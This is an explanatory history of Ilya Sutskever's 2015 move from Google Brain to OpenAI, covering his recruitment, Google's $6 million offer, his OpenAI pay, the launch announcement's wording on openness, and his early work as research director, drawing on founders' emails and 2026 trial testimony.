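# Ilya Sutskever's move from Google to OpenAI in 2015

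## Who was Sutskever in 2015, and how was he drawn into the plan for a new lab?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who helped make deep learning the dominant method in artificial intelligence. In December 2015 he left his job as a research scientist at Google to become research director of OpenAI, a nonprofit lab he was founding with Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and a handful of other researchers. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which gives startups money and advice in return for shares. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Sutskever later testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join them, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

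Much of the evidence about his move comes from a lawsuit. Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in an advisory verdict, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The two sides put years of the founders' emails and text messages on the record, along with Brockman's private journal. OpenAI (2024) also published a selection of emails on its website, in a post arguing that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company.

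The emails are good evidence of what people wrote in 2015, though each side picked the ones that helped its case. The testimony came about ten years later, from people with a lot at stake. Altman and Brockman were defendants, and Sutskever, though not a defendant, told the court that his share of OpenAI was worth about $7 billion.

### Sutskever's work before OpenAI

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on data instead of writing rules by hand. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations with adjustable numbers. To train one to recognise cats, a programmer feeds in a labelled photo, measures how far off the network's answer is, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can label photos it was not trained on.

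For a long time most AI software did not work this way. Brockman, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recalled asking his professors at Harvard whether he could do some AI research. They showed him language software built on hard-coded grammar, and he concluded that it would never lead to AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually every intellectual task about as well as a person. (In a later post written together, Brockman and Sutskever used an economic definition: automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)

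Sutskever spent his first years in the Soviet Union and grew up in Jerusalem from the age of five. He began working on neural networks as a student at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers. In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a neural network that identified objects in photographs. It won that year's main image recognition contest by a wide margin, which changed the minds of many researchers who had ignored neural networks. Brockman, then at Stripe, remembered that a new "deep learning for X" seemed to appear on a programmers' news site every day.

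Looking back on those years in a July 2017 email to Musk and Brockman, Sutskever wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about AI had been "right all along" and had needed modern hardware to work. AlexNet alone could not support a claim that strong. But the claim helps explain why Sutskever, who had backed the method before most of the field did, was so valuable to anyone starting a lab.

In 2013, Google bought DNNresearch, Hinton and his students' small company, and hired Sutskever (Mollman, 2023, *Who is Ilya Sutskever*). By then he had also been a postdoctoral researcher in Andrew Ng's group at Stanford. At Google he joined Google Brain, the company's deep learning group in California.

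His best-known work there, with two colleagues, was sequence-to-sequence learning, which extended the success with images to language. In translation, for example, one network reads an English sentence such as "the cat is asleep" word by word and turns it into a list of numbers. A second network uses those numbers to write a French sentence, "le chat dort", also one word at a time. Handling the difference in length, here four words in and three out, was the hard part, because earlier networks mostly needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size. The programmers supply only a large number of sentence pairs, with no dictionary or grammar. The same method works in principle for any task that turns one string of symbols into another, such as answering a question or summarising a page.

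### Google Brain, DeepMind and the fear of Google

In 2015 Sutskever worked at Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs. The other was DeepMind, a London company led by Demis Hassabis, which Google bought in 2014 and kept separate from Brain. Accounts of this story often confuse the two. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, describes Sutskever in its trial coverage as a leading scientist at "Google Deep Mind".

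Brain and DeepMind also differed in their access to compute, the computing power used to train and test AI models. In the July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks, and that Facebook's lab had perhaps 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind, he wrote, allotted 50 to each researcher and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go. These are a competitor's estimates from two years after he left, so they are only a rough guide to 2015. Still, he had worked at Brain, and he described a well-equipped Californian group whose London sister lab partly depended on it for hardware.

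Google had bought Hinton's company and then DeepMind within about a year, and to outsiders its two labs looked like a single large concentration of talent. Musk testified in April 2026 that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He also traced OpenAI's founding to an argument about AI with Google co-founder Larry Page.

"All" is an exaggeration. In an email of 22 November 2015, Musk worried about looking hopeless next to what "Google or Facebook" were spending, and Altman had thought that spring that many of the best people could be hired away. But the plan for a new lab did start from the basic worry, which appears in the emails of the time, that one company was far ahead and pulling further ahead.

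### From an email to a dinner

On the evening of 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit of some kind would hold the technology for the world, and the people working on it would get startup-like pay if the project succeeded. Altman thought he could get many of the top 50 or so researchers. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

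A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would begin with 7 to 10 people in a spare building in Mountain View and would aim to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". The researchers would get a competitive salary and shares in YC, so that their financial gain would not depend on what they built. Five people would govern the lab: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was unclear. Altman wrote that at some point they would find someone to run the team, but that person "probably shouldn't be on the governance board".

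He also asked Musk to visit about once a month, or at least to support the project in public, because either would help with recruiting. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

Altman does not name Sutskever or any other researcher in either email. In June the founders had a location, a pay scheme and a list of overseers, but no scientist.

Brockman became involved at about this time, as he was leaving Stripe. Its co-founder Patrick Collison sent him to Altman for advice, hoping that Altman would persuade him to stay. Brockman told Stratechery that within three minutes he and Altman discovered they were both thinking about doing something in AI. He gave much the same account under oath in 2026, according to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Both accounts are Brockman's own, so his testimony doesn't independently confirm what he told Stratechery.

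How Altman reached Sutskever is less certain. The main source is Altman's own account in a Bloomberg interview, which *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) summarised for Fortune. As Altman looked for partners, people kept recommending Sutskever, whose name they knew from AlexNet. Altman said that he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference, caught him in a hallway and pitched the idea, and they agreed to have dinner. He also recalled that wanting to build AGI was so far outside the mainstream that people were afraid to talk to him.

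Dyos dates this to 2014, but the summer of 2015 looks like a better guess. The emails show Altman still asking Musk in late May 2015 whether the project was a good idea, and Brockman also dates his first talk with Altman about AI to 2015. Altman may have misremembered the date by a year, or Fortune may have taken the year from his remark about AGI's reputation and applied it to the hallway meeting. Altman may also have first approached Sutskever in 2014 about something vaguer, though the 2015 emails contain no sign of this.

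The evidence for the dinner with the whole group is stronger. In a blog post from his time as OpenAI's chief technology officer, Brockman dated it to August 2015 and listed Musk, Altman, Sutskever, himself and "a handful of others". He wrote that each guest came with his own ideas, but Musk and Altman already had a clear vision of a project to build safe AI for the benefit of humanity. In court, Brockman added that the dinner was in Menlo Park, that the subject was AGI, that Musk arrived an hour late, and that he himself got a lift home with Altman. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) dates the dinner less precisely, to a few weeks after a party that summer, which is compatible with August. This may also be the dinner that Altman and Sutskever agreed on in the hallway, though they could equally have met alone first.

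### A "technical visionary"

After the dinner, Altman and Brockman began to assemble a team. Brockman wrote in his blog post that he could build software and hire people, and Altman could raise money, but "we needed an AI technical visionary", someone whose intuition and ideas could guide the work.

A lab with no product can offer researchers little except the chance to work on the right problems with good colleagues, and neither Altman nor Brockman could judge which problems were right. By his own account, Brockman spent OpenAI's first three years wanting to become a machine learning expert and making little progress. Sutskever had the judgement they lacked, and other researchers knew it. In a blog post praising Brockman as a recruiter, Altman mentions that he once suggested Brockman should "co-lead the organization with Ilya", which he calls a non-traditional idea. Altman doesn't date the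 suggestion, but it fits the division of labour that the founders settled on between an engineer and a scientist.

Brockman then invited the researchers he had picked out to a one-day offsite in Napa, north of San Francisco. He described it on the podcast The Knowledge Project, in the episode *OpenAI Co-Founder*, which came out on 22 April 2026, days before the trial. According to Summify's *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he wanted to get past a "symmetry problem", presumably that nobody wished to commit before the others did. No one had a formal offer yet, which puts the trip between the August dinner and 22 November, when Brockman sent Musk the template of the offer letter he was already using.

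Sutskever was there. By Brockman's account the group came away with a technical plan in three steps, which OpenAI has largely followed ever since:

1. Solve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.
2. Solve unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in data that no one has labelled.
3. Gradually learn more complicated things.

The claim that OpenAI kept to these steps for a decade deserves some caution, since the third is vague enough to cover almost anything. The offsite gave Sutskever an afternoon's evidence of who his colleagues would be and what they would work on, which a hallway pitch could not. Brockman told the jury that before the launch, perhaps on the same outing, the group sat in traffic for an hour and a half and hardly noticed because they were enjoying the conversation.

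Nearly all of this account comes from the people who recruited Sutskever. On his personal web page he calls his time at Google Brain "three wonderful years" and gives no reason for leaving. In court in May 2026 he spoke of his belief in OpenAI's mission, but by then the two sides in the case were fighting over that mission.

The closest record of his thinking at the time is a set of text messages to Brockman, which Lopatto and Lawler quote from the trial. Sutskever wrote that Musk might spend half a day a week with them, and "I worry that our work environment can become very stressful". He added that this would be hard to stop, since Musk would be paying for the lab. He writes about the arrangement as still to come, so the messages probably date from before the launch. They suggest that he was picturing himself in the job, and that Musk's fame did not keep him from seeing its drawbacks.

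On 20 November 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that the board of the lab, which he then called "YC AI", would be "you, me, and Ilya", with two outsiders to be added later by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. In June Altman had wanted to keep whoever ran the research off the governing board, and had proposed filling it with wealthy founders, including Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz. By November those three were off the list, and Sutskever, a scientist, was to have one of the first three seats and a vote on what was safe to release.

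Musk objected to the tie to YC and to the nonprofit structure, but not to Sutskever. Two days later Brockman told Musk that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking about new names for the lab. Sutskever still worked for Google and did not give Altman his final answer until 11 December, the day of the launch.

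## What did Google and OpenAI offer him, and how did he decide?

Google offered Sutskever $6 million a year, according to reports of his testimony on 11 May 2026. OpenAI paid him about $1.9 million in 2016, his first year there, which was less than a third of Google's offer. More than half of his 2016 pay was a bonus.

### Google's $6 million

WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* describes the offer as annual compensation, but doesn't report when Google made it, how many years it covered or how much of it was stock. Most of it was probably stock. In early 2016, according to an email from Brockman, Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, another Brain researcher, $165,000 a year in cash and $600,000 in stock.

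*Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026), a post on the trial from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, differs from the other accounts in saying that Google offered him the money to work for DeepMind. Google owned DeepMind, so this is possible, but it looks more like another case of someone confusing DeepMind with Google Brain, where Sutskever already worked. In the only email from the time that mentions a bid for him, Brockman attributes it to Google. Brockman was hoping to hire Goodfellow, and on 21 February 2016 he told Musk he didn't know what would happen if Google started throwing around "the numbers they threw at Ilya".

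Brockman gave no figure, but he was writing ten weeks after the launch and years before anyone sued, so his remark is good evidence that Google made Sutskever an unusually large offer. Sutskever said something similar in 2018, when his OpenAI pay became public. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018), a report for The New York Times, quoted him: "I turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI." This fits the later testimony, since $6 million is a little over three times $1.9 million. He spoke of "offers" in the plural, so Google may have raised its bid more than once, or another company may have tried to hire him too.

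Brockman's February email also listed what other companies were paying or offering researchers. Set beside those figures, $6 million is extraordinary.

| Researcher | Company | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Google (offer, from his 2026 testimony) | $6 million |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook's AI lab (spoken offer) | about $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook (current pay) | $800,000, much of it stock |
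| Ian Goodfellow | Google (current pay) | $765,000, of which $600,000 in stock |
| Various people | Apple (offers) | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock |
| John Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000 |

Brockman called Goodfellow the best person on Brain, yet Google's offer to Sutskever was nearly eight times Goodfellow's pay. The gap may be partly because Goodfellow's figure was his ordinary pay from before OpenAI made him an offer, while Google was bidding against OpenAI for Sutskever. Google also stood to lose more than one scientist. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI startup called Skymind, told Metz that "when you hire a star, you are not just hiring a star," meaning that other researchers follow.

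### What OpenAI paid him

OpenAI was a nonprofit, so it had to publish a yearly tax filing that named its best-paid staff. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of such filings, puts Sutskever's pay for 2016 at $1,900,000, plus $12,282 in other compensation. Siviq, a website that republishes the underlying data, has the breakdown: a base salary of $900,000 and a bonus of $1,000,000. (Siviq's own summary table sets the bonuses against the wrong people, but this is the only split that adds up to his total.)

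The million was probably a signing bonus, since Metz reported that the 2016 figures included signing bonuses. Goodfellow, who joined OpenAI in March 2016, received a bonus of $600,000, exactly the value of the stock Google had been giving him each year. OpenAI may have been compensating him for a year of lost stock, and may have done the same for Sutskever on a larger scale.

His pay then fell to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018, bringing his three-year total to about $2.8 million. If Google had paid him $6 million a year, he would have earned $18 million in the same period. Nobody knows whether Google's offer would have lasted that long, but the first year's figures probably understate how much he gave up.

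For OpenAI, however, $1.9 million was a lot of money. The lab spent $11.2 million in 2016, including $7.1 million on its 52 employees, and more than a quarter of the staff costs went to Sutskever. Cloud computing for the whole lab cost $2.3 million, not much more than his pay.

### The terms for everyone else

OpenAI's standard offer was much lower. In November 2015 Brockman was sending recruits offer letters with a salary of $175,000. By February 2016 the founding team had $275,000 each, plus 0.25% of YC stock.

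The stock was hard to value. Brockman expected that no one could sell it for eight years, and he discounted its value by 20% for each year. On that basis, he wrote, 12 basis points were worth the same as a $125,000 bonus and might sell for about $750,000 after the eight years. By the same calculation, a founder's 25 basis points were worth roughly $260,000 in early 2016 and might eventually sell for about $1.5 million. Founders could also swap the stock for a yearly bonus of $125,000, or for equivalent shares in YC or Musk's SpaceX.

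People who joined after the launch got a $175,000 salary and a target bonus of $125,000, which depended on performance. Brockman wanted to keep salaries mostly flat and reward the strongest people through the bonus.

Sutskever's pay did not follow these rules. In the February email, Brockman lists three "special cases": himself, Sutskever and Trevor Blackwell, another member of the founding group. He doesn't describe their terms, but the tax filing shows what he and Sutskever were paid. Brockman took less than the standard salary, drawing $175,000 in 2016, the original amount without the raise. Sutskever's base salary alone was more than three times the founders' $275,000 that Schulman received.

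On 8 December, Musk drafted an opening for OpenAI's launch announcement which admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", and Altman kept the line in his own version. Sutskever's pay was lower than Google's offer, but in 2016 OpenAI paid him more than any other company on Brockman's list was paying or offering anyone.

### The last days before the launch

The founders planned to announce OpenAI on Friday 11 December 2015, at the end of the week when much of the field was in Montreal for NIPS, the main annual machine learning conference. The timing was good for launching a research lab, but it also meant that the recruits were in the same building as their current and would-be employers.

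At 11:30 that morning, Altman emailed Musk that he had just heard DeepMind was going to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS". He asked whether Musk would mind him raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, to show that OpenAI would look after them.

Altman was passing on a rumour, and the emails don't show what DeepMind eventually offered or to whom. The only DeepMind figure in Brockman's February list, $250,000 for Schulman, is not massive.

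Musk replied, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?", without addressing the raise. He offered to phone anyone who seemed uncertain, and wrote that he had told Emma, presumably an assistant, that this was his "absolute top priority 24/7". He later called hiring Sutskever "one of the toughest recruiting battles I've ever had", Fortune (2023) reported.

Altman answered at 12:15: "yes committed committed. just gave his word." Twenty minutes later he added that everyone felt great and that the news would go out at 1:30 pm Pacific time.

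Musk's wording suggests that Sutskever had already tentatively agreed, which fits Sutskever's part in the November planning. Google's offer probably made him reconsider, though no email gives its date.

Sutskever probably committed about an hour and a quarter before the planned announcement. Altman gave the announcement time in Pacific time, but the emails don't show a time zone. In another of the released threads, Musk forwarded a message at 8:18 am that had been sent to him at 10:12 am Central time, which fits if his clock was on Pacific time and he forwarded it six minutes later. The estimate assumes that the 11 December emails are also in Pacific time. If they are in Montreal time, the gap was a little over four hours.

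The founders may have held back the launch until Sutskever decided, though none of the emails from that day mentions a delay. Altman gave Musk a release time only after Sutskever had committed. That would fit a delay, but it would also fit if the founders had always meant to launch on Friday afternoon and Sutskever took until lunchtime to decide. A refusal would have caused trouble, because they were about to present him publicly as their research director.

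The raise came the next day, the Saturday when Altman expected DeepMind's offers. Brockman wrote in February that OpenAI had increased everyone's salary by $100,000 without being asked. In return it wanted "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers". Sutskever had already given his word, so the raise can't have persuaded him.

Business Insider's *Sam Altman once told Elon Musk he worried Google Deepmind was trying* (2024) quotes Musk's warning that OpenAI would get "whipped by Deepmind" as though it belonged to the same exchange. But Musk wrote it on 22 February 2016, when Brockman asked how far to go in matching other companies' pay and Musk advised, "Let's go higher."

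### Why he chose OpenAI

Sutskever has said little in public about his reasons. He came closest to explaining his choice in 2018, when he told Metz that he had turned down the other offers, that others had done the same, and that he expected pay at OpenAI to rise as it pursued its "mission of ensuring powerful AI benefits all of humanity". He implied that the mission was worth the pay cut but did not quite say so. He was also speaking for OpenAI, when a nonprofit's seven-figure salary had become news.

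Other statements show that he took the mission seriously, though none dates from 2015. In September 2017 he and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They were objecting to a plan that could have given Musk, their main funder, control of the company, so the message carried some risk. In 2026 Sutskever testified in court that OpenAI's mission was larger than its legal structure, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported. That testimony helped OpenAI's case and is weaker evidence of what he thought a decade earlier.

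The closest evidence from the day itself is secondhand. Altman told Musk that people were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Altman didn't name who said it, and he had good reason to reassure Musk, his funder.

Colleagues probably mattered as well. On the trip to Napa, Sutskever had seen who he would be working with, and Brockman later described the two of them as "joined at the hip", according to WIRED. Some of those colleagues were making similar sacrifices, which probably made his own easier. Zaremba had a spoken offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook, and the founders' salary of $275,000 was 22% of that, a steeper cut than Sutskever's, leaving out the YC stock. Sutskever was the best-known scientist in the group, so his decision to join also made it safer for the others to commit.

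The evidence that Sutskever moved for more freedom is mixed. At Google he was one research scientist in a very large company, while at OpenAI he would direct the research. But he did not immediately get the board seat that Altman had planned for him. OpenAI's filing for 2016 lists Musk, Altman and the chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as directors, but not Sutskever. He also gave up a great deal of compute, so if he had only wanted to run the experiments he liked, he had good reasons to stay at Google.

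Google was clearly the better choice financially, but money is still part of the explanation for Sutskever's move. OpenAI's salary of $900,000 and bonus of $1 million let him follow his convictions and still become wealthy. OpenAI broke its own pay rules to give him this, so somebody there presumably doubted that the mission would be enough. It is unknown whether he asked for it, or whether they had agreed on the figures by 11 December. Goodfellow's return to Google after 11 months suggests that pay could bring a researcher in but not necessarily keep him. Sutskever stayed until 2024, even though his pay in 2018 was less than a third of Schulman's.

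By then he may have hoped for something better, because the founders had been discussing a for-profit company since 2017. OpenAI created one in 2019. He testified that his stake in it was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

This fortune can't explain his decision in 2015. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give, and the founding team was offered stock in YC or SpaceX instead. Musk suggested to Altman in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it might work better, but nothing in the emails indicates that anyone promised Sutskever shares in such a company.

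The stake affects how much weight his testimony deserves. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) reported that he confirmed its size when Musk's lawyer asked. Musk's side tried to have the judge treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake. But he was not an ally of Altman's by then, and he told the same court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty. His 2018 remark is a useful check on the size of Google's offer, because he made it before OpenAI had any shares to give him.

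## What did OpenAI say it was for, and what did Sutskever do as research director?

Brockman and Sutskever signed the announcement of OpenAI on 11 December 2015. They wrote that the lab's goal was to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and that as a nonprofit it would not need to earn anyone a return. Sutskever directed the research from then on. In early 2016 he thought the main thing missing was ideas, but by the summer of 2017 he was asking Musk for thousands more GPUs.

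### The announcement

Much of the text, which is still on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015), is a short history of AI. Researchers had once expected that solving chess would show them how to build human-level intelligence, but a program could play chess by searching through a huge number of moves. Deep learning looked more general. Brockman and Sutskever expected AI to become less and less limited until, in the extreme case, it matched people at virtually every intellectual task. They were describing AGI, though they didn't use the term. They found it equally hard to imagine how much good and how much damage it could do. Since nobody could predict when it would arrive, they wanted a leading lab that would put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests.

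OpenAI's promise on publishing was fairly loose. It would "strongly encourage" its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world, which left it room to hold some work back. Journalists mostly missed this. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, told Fortune's readers that any advances would be public. Altman also missed or ignored it, promising in a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone".

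Sutskever was research director and Brockman was chief technology officer. The other founding members were Schulman, Zaremba and Blackwell, along with Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and the five outside advisers included Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning.

### The billion dollars

According to the announcement, the funders had committed $1 billion, and the lab expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Besides Musk, Altman and Brockman, the funders included the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, and companies such as Amazon Web Services. The money would arrive over a long period, according to the opening of Levy's interview, which pbokelly (2015) copied onto a blog in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers*.

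Brockman and Altman had planned on $100 million, but in his email of 22 November Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion instead. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

Donors gave far less than they had pledged. In a March 2024 post that Sutskever also signed, OpenAI (2024) reported under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else, or roughly $135 million in all, less than a seventh of the pledge. *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026) reports that Altman told the court Musk gave 28% of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020. If Musk's share was the $38 million usually cited in the case, the total was about $136 million, which fits OpenAI's figures.

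Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes the launch pledge as a commitment by Musk to give as much as $1 billion. The announcement describes it as a joint commitment, and Musk's promise to make up the difference appeared only in his private email. Taken literally, that promise left him more than $800 million short, but he had set no date for paying, and he left OpenAI in February 2018.

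The shortfall made little difference to Sutskever's work at first, because the lab spent only $11.2 million in 2016, but it mattered once he wanted much bigger computers.

### From "YC AI" to OpenAI

An earlier version of the announcement survives as YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*. It is undated but is probably the draft that Brockman sent Musk on 22 November, since it has the $100 million figure and the old name. It already lists Sutskever as research director, but Musk and Altman only as advisers. The founding members include Keith Adams, who was no longer listed at the launch.

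The draft describes the lab's ambitions more openly. It gives the lab's long-term goal as "to build beneficial AGI", which humankind should achieve together and the world should own, like the International Space Station. It also mentions existential risk, or a threat to humanity's survival. According to the draft, the lab would work first on unsupervised and reinforcement learning, the first two steps of the plan from the Napa trip.

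Musk wanted the text to say less about YC and appeal more to the general public, with a longer version for recruits. On 8 December he wrote a new opening, and Altman sent back a revision about an hour later. Most of the published opening comes from these two drafts, including the idea that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". Somebody then replaced the admission in these drafts that the pay was low with the statement that "the work is difficult".

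The wording on how widely to share AI changed several times:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| "YC AI" draft, probably November 2015 | work shared freely "at the researchers' discretion and with an exception for safety" |
| Musk, 8 December | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" |
| Altman, 8 December | "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" |
| Copies made on 11 December | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
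| OpenAI's website now | "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" |

The safety exception disappeared from the opening that Musk and Altman drafted, came back in a weaker form at the launch, and then disappeared again. Two people independently copied the launch text that day, and both copies include the word "safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, and *Introducing OpenAI* (Durusau, 2015) appeared on a personal blog. OpenAI's present page has the same date but omits "safely".

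OpenAI removed the word "safely" well before it became more commercial. Nonprofit Quarterly's *From Rosie the Robot to the Terminator* (2016) quotes the whole paragraph without it in June 2016, almost three years before OpenAI had a for-profit arm. The blog Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes the phrase without it on 17 December, six days after the launch, though the quotation isn't exact elsewhere. Perhaps somebody just thought "as is possible safely" was clumsy English. Keeping the word would have helped OpenAI later, when Musk accused it of abandoning openness.

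### What "open" meant to Sutskever

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court records emailed Musk about the interviews he and Altman had been giving. The sender warned that open-sourcing AI, meaning releasing the code for anyone to use, would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might make things worse. The email linked to the Slate Star Codex essay.

That essay describes a race between Dr. Good, who would test a powerful AI until he was sure it was safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first and is faster because he skips the testing. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join him and give him a long enough lead to test the AI. If he publishes everything he learns, he loses that lead, and Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on.

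How bad this would be depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, many groups will have AIs of similar strength, and Slate Star Codex accepts that openness could stop any one of them from becoming too powerful. The essay's greater concern is a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human in perhaps a month. Nobody would have time to correct a mistake or build a rival system, so giving everyone the plans would mostly help whoever was least careful.

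Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He began by restating the argument that if a hard takeoff happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. He didn't say how likely he thought this was, but he didn't dispute the reasoning.

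He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI "after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

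Sharing its research helped the new lab recruit, because researchers build their reputations on published work. OpenAI could also put off secrecy, since Sutskever thought nobody yet had the ideas needed to build a dangerous system.

The email became important in 2024, when Musk sued OpenAI and called it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported. OpenAI replied that Musk had always understood the mission didn't require open-sourcing AGI. It quoted Sutskever's email in the main text of its post, ending the quotation with an ellipsis just before the words about recruitment.

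Those words are the best evidence that the public message was misleading. In December, Altman had promised to give the public everything the lab developed. Three weeks later, Sutskever told his co-founders that full openness was temporary, and useful for hiring. A researcher who joined because of Altman's promise would have had reason to feel deceived.

In OpenAI's defence, the founders had never planned to release everything. In his June 2015 email to Musk, Altman expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". The announcement only encouraged publication, and it originally included the word "safely". The founders also did not try to hide their reservations for long. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a WIRED fact-checker explaining that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved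 the answer.

This is a good defence of the announcement Sutskever signed, but not of what Altman told Levy. Musk can hardly say the email misled him, since he agreed with it. But Sutskever argued for secrecy on safety grounds and said nothing about keeping research from competitors to protect a business, so the email is weak support for commercial secrecy.

### The board's veto

Slate Star Codex hoped that OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had planned one. Under the bylaws he described to Musk on 20 November 2015, the board could veto dangerous releases, and the researchers' employment contracts were to refer to this rule. Neither Musk's reply nor the announcement mentioned the rule.

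It is unclear whether the rule ever made it into the bylaws. If it did, it doesn't seem to have led to a working procedure. In June 2016 OpenAI (2016) was still trying to "solidify" its governance and promised to share its thoughts later that year. OpenAI had 60 staff when it wrote an undated "About" page, probably in the second half of 2017, about two years after Altman's email. There it wrote that it expected, "in the long term", to create formal processes for keeping dangerous technologies private.

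### Directing the research

Sutskever's first big public statement as research director was a list of technical goals, which he published on 20 June 2016 with Brockman, Altman and Musk. His name came first. OpenAI would build:

- a way to measure how well one AI agent could do what its user wanted across many games, robot tasks and language tasks
- a robot, bought off the shelf, that could do basic housework
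- an agent that could carry out complex instructions in ordinary language, and ask when they were unclear
- a single agent that could learn to play a wide variety of games.

Sutskever and his co-authors intended the projects partly as a way to develop learning methods general enough to work elsewhere. They kept a large share of the lab's effort for basic research because "our current ideas will not be enough". Two of OpenAI's releases that year, Gym and Universe, were software for training and testing agents of this kind.

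Hiring was the other constant concern. On launch day Musk told the team that recruiting the best people was its most important task. Brockman handled the offers, at least in the surviving emails, and Sutskever's role was more to judge what the lab needed. By July 2017 the lab had 55 people, and Sutskever wanted 200 by January 2020 because it was short of "smart people trying out ideas".

He also reported to Musk, sending him an update on 12 June 2017 that he meant to be the first of one every two weeks, partly so that the lab could make better use of Musk's visits. The main project was a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. Sutskever promised to solve the simpler one-against-one version in a month. By OpenAI's account, the program beat the world's best one-against-one players on 11 August, two months after the update. The robotics team was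 working on a mechanical hand that he hoped would solve a Rubik's cube or spin a pen within six months. He admitted that work on learning new games quickly was "not where we want to be".

Sutskever was particularly excited about self-play, in which copies of a program compete against each other. Because a player's opponent improves along with it, the task never becomes too easy. He called this getting "something out of nothing", since a game with simple rules can require a very complex strategy. He considered self-play a key path to AGI.

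Some of his forecasts were far too optimistic. In July 2017 he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. He also expected OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a neural network, by the end of August. Researchers were still working on both problems years later.

Sutskever's title throughout this period was research director. Fortune (2023) reported that he joined as chief scientist in 2015, but this contradicts the announcement, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI says it will build a household robot and intelligent agents* still called him research director in June 2016. He seems to have kept the title into 2018, but exactly when it changed is unknown.

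### From ideas to compute

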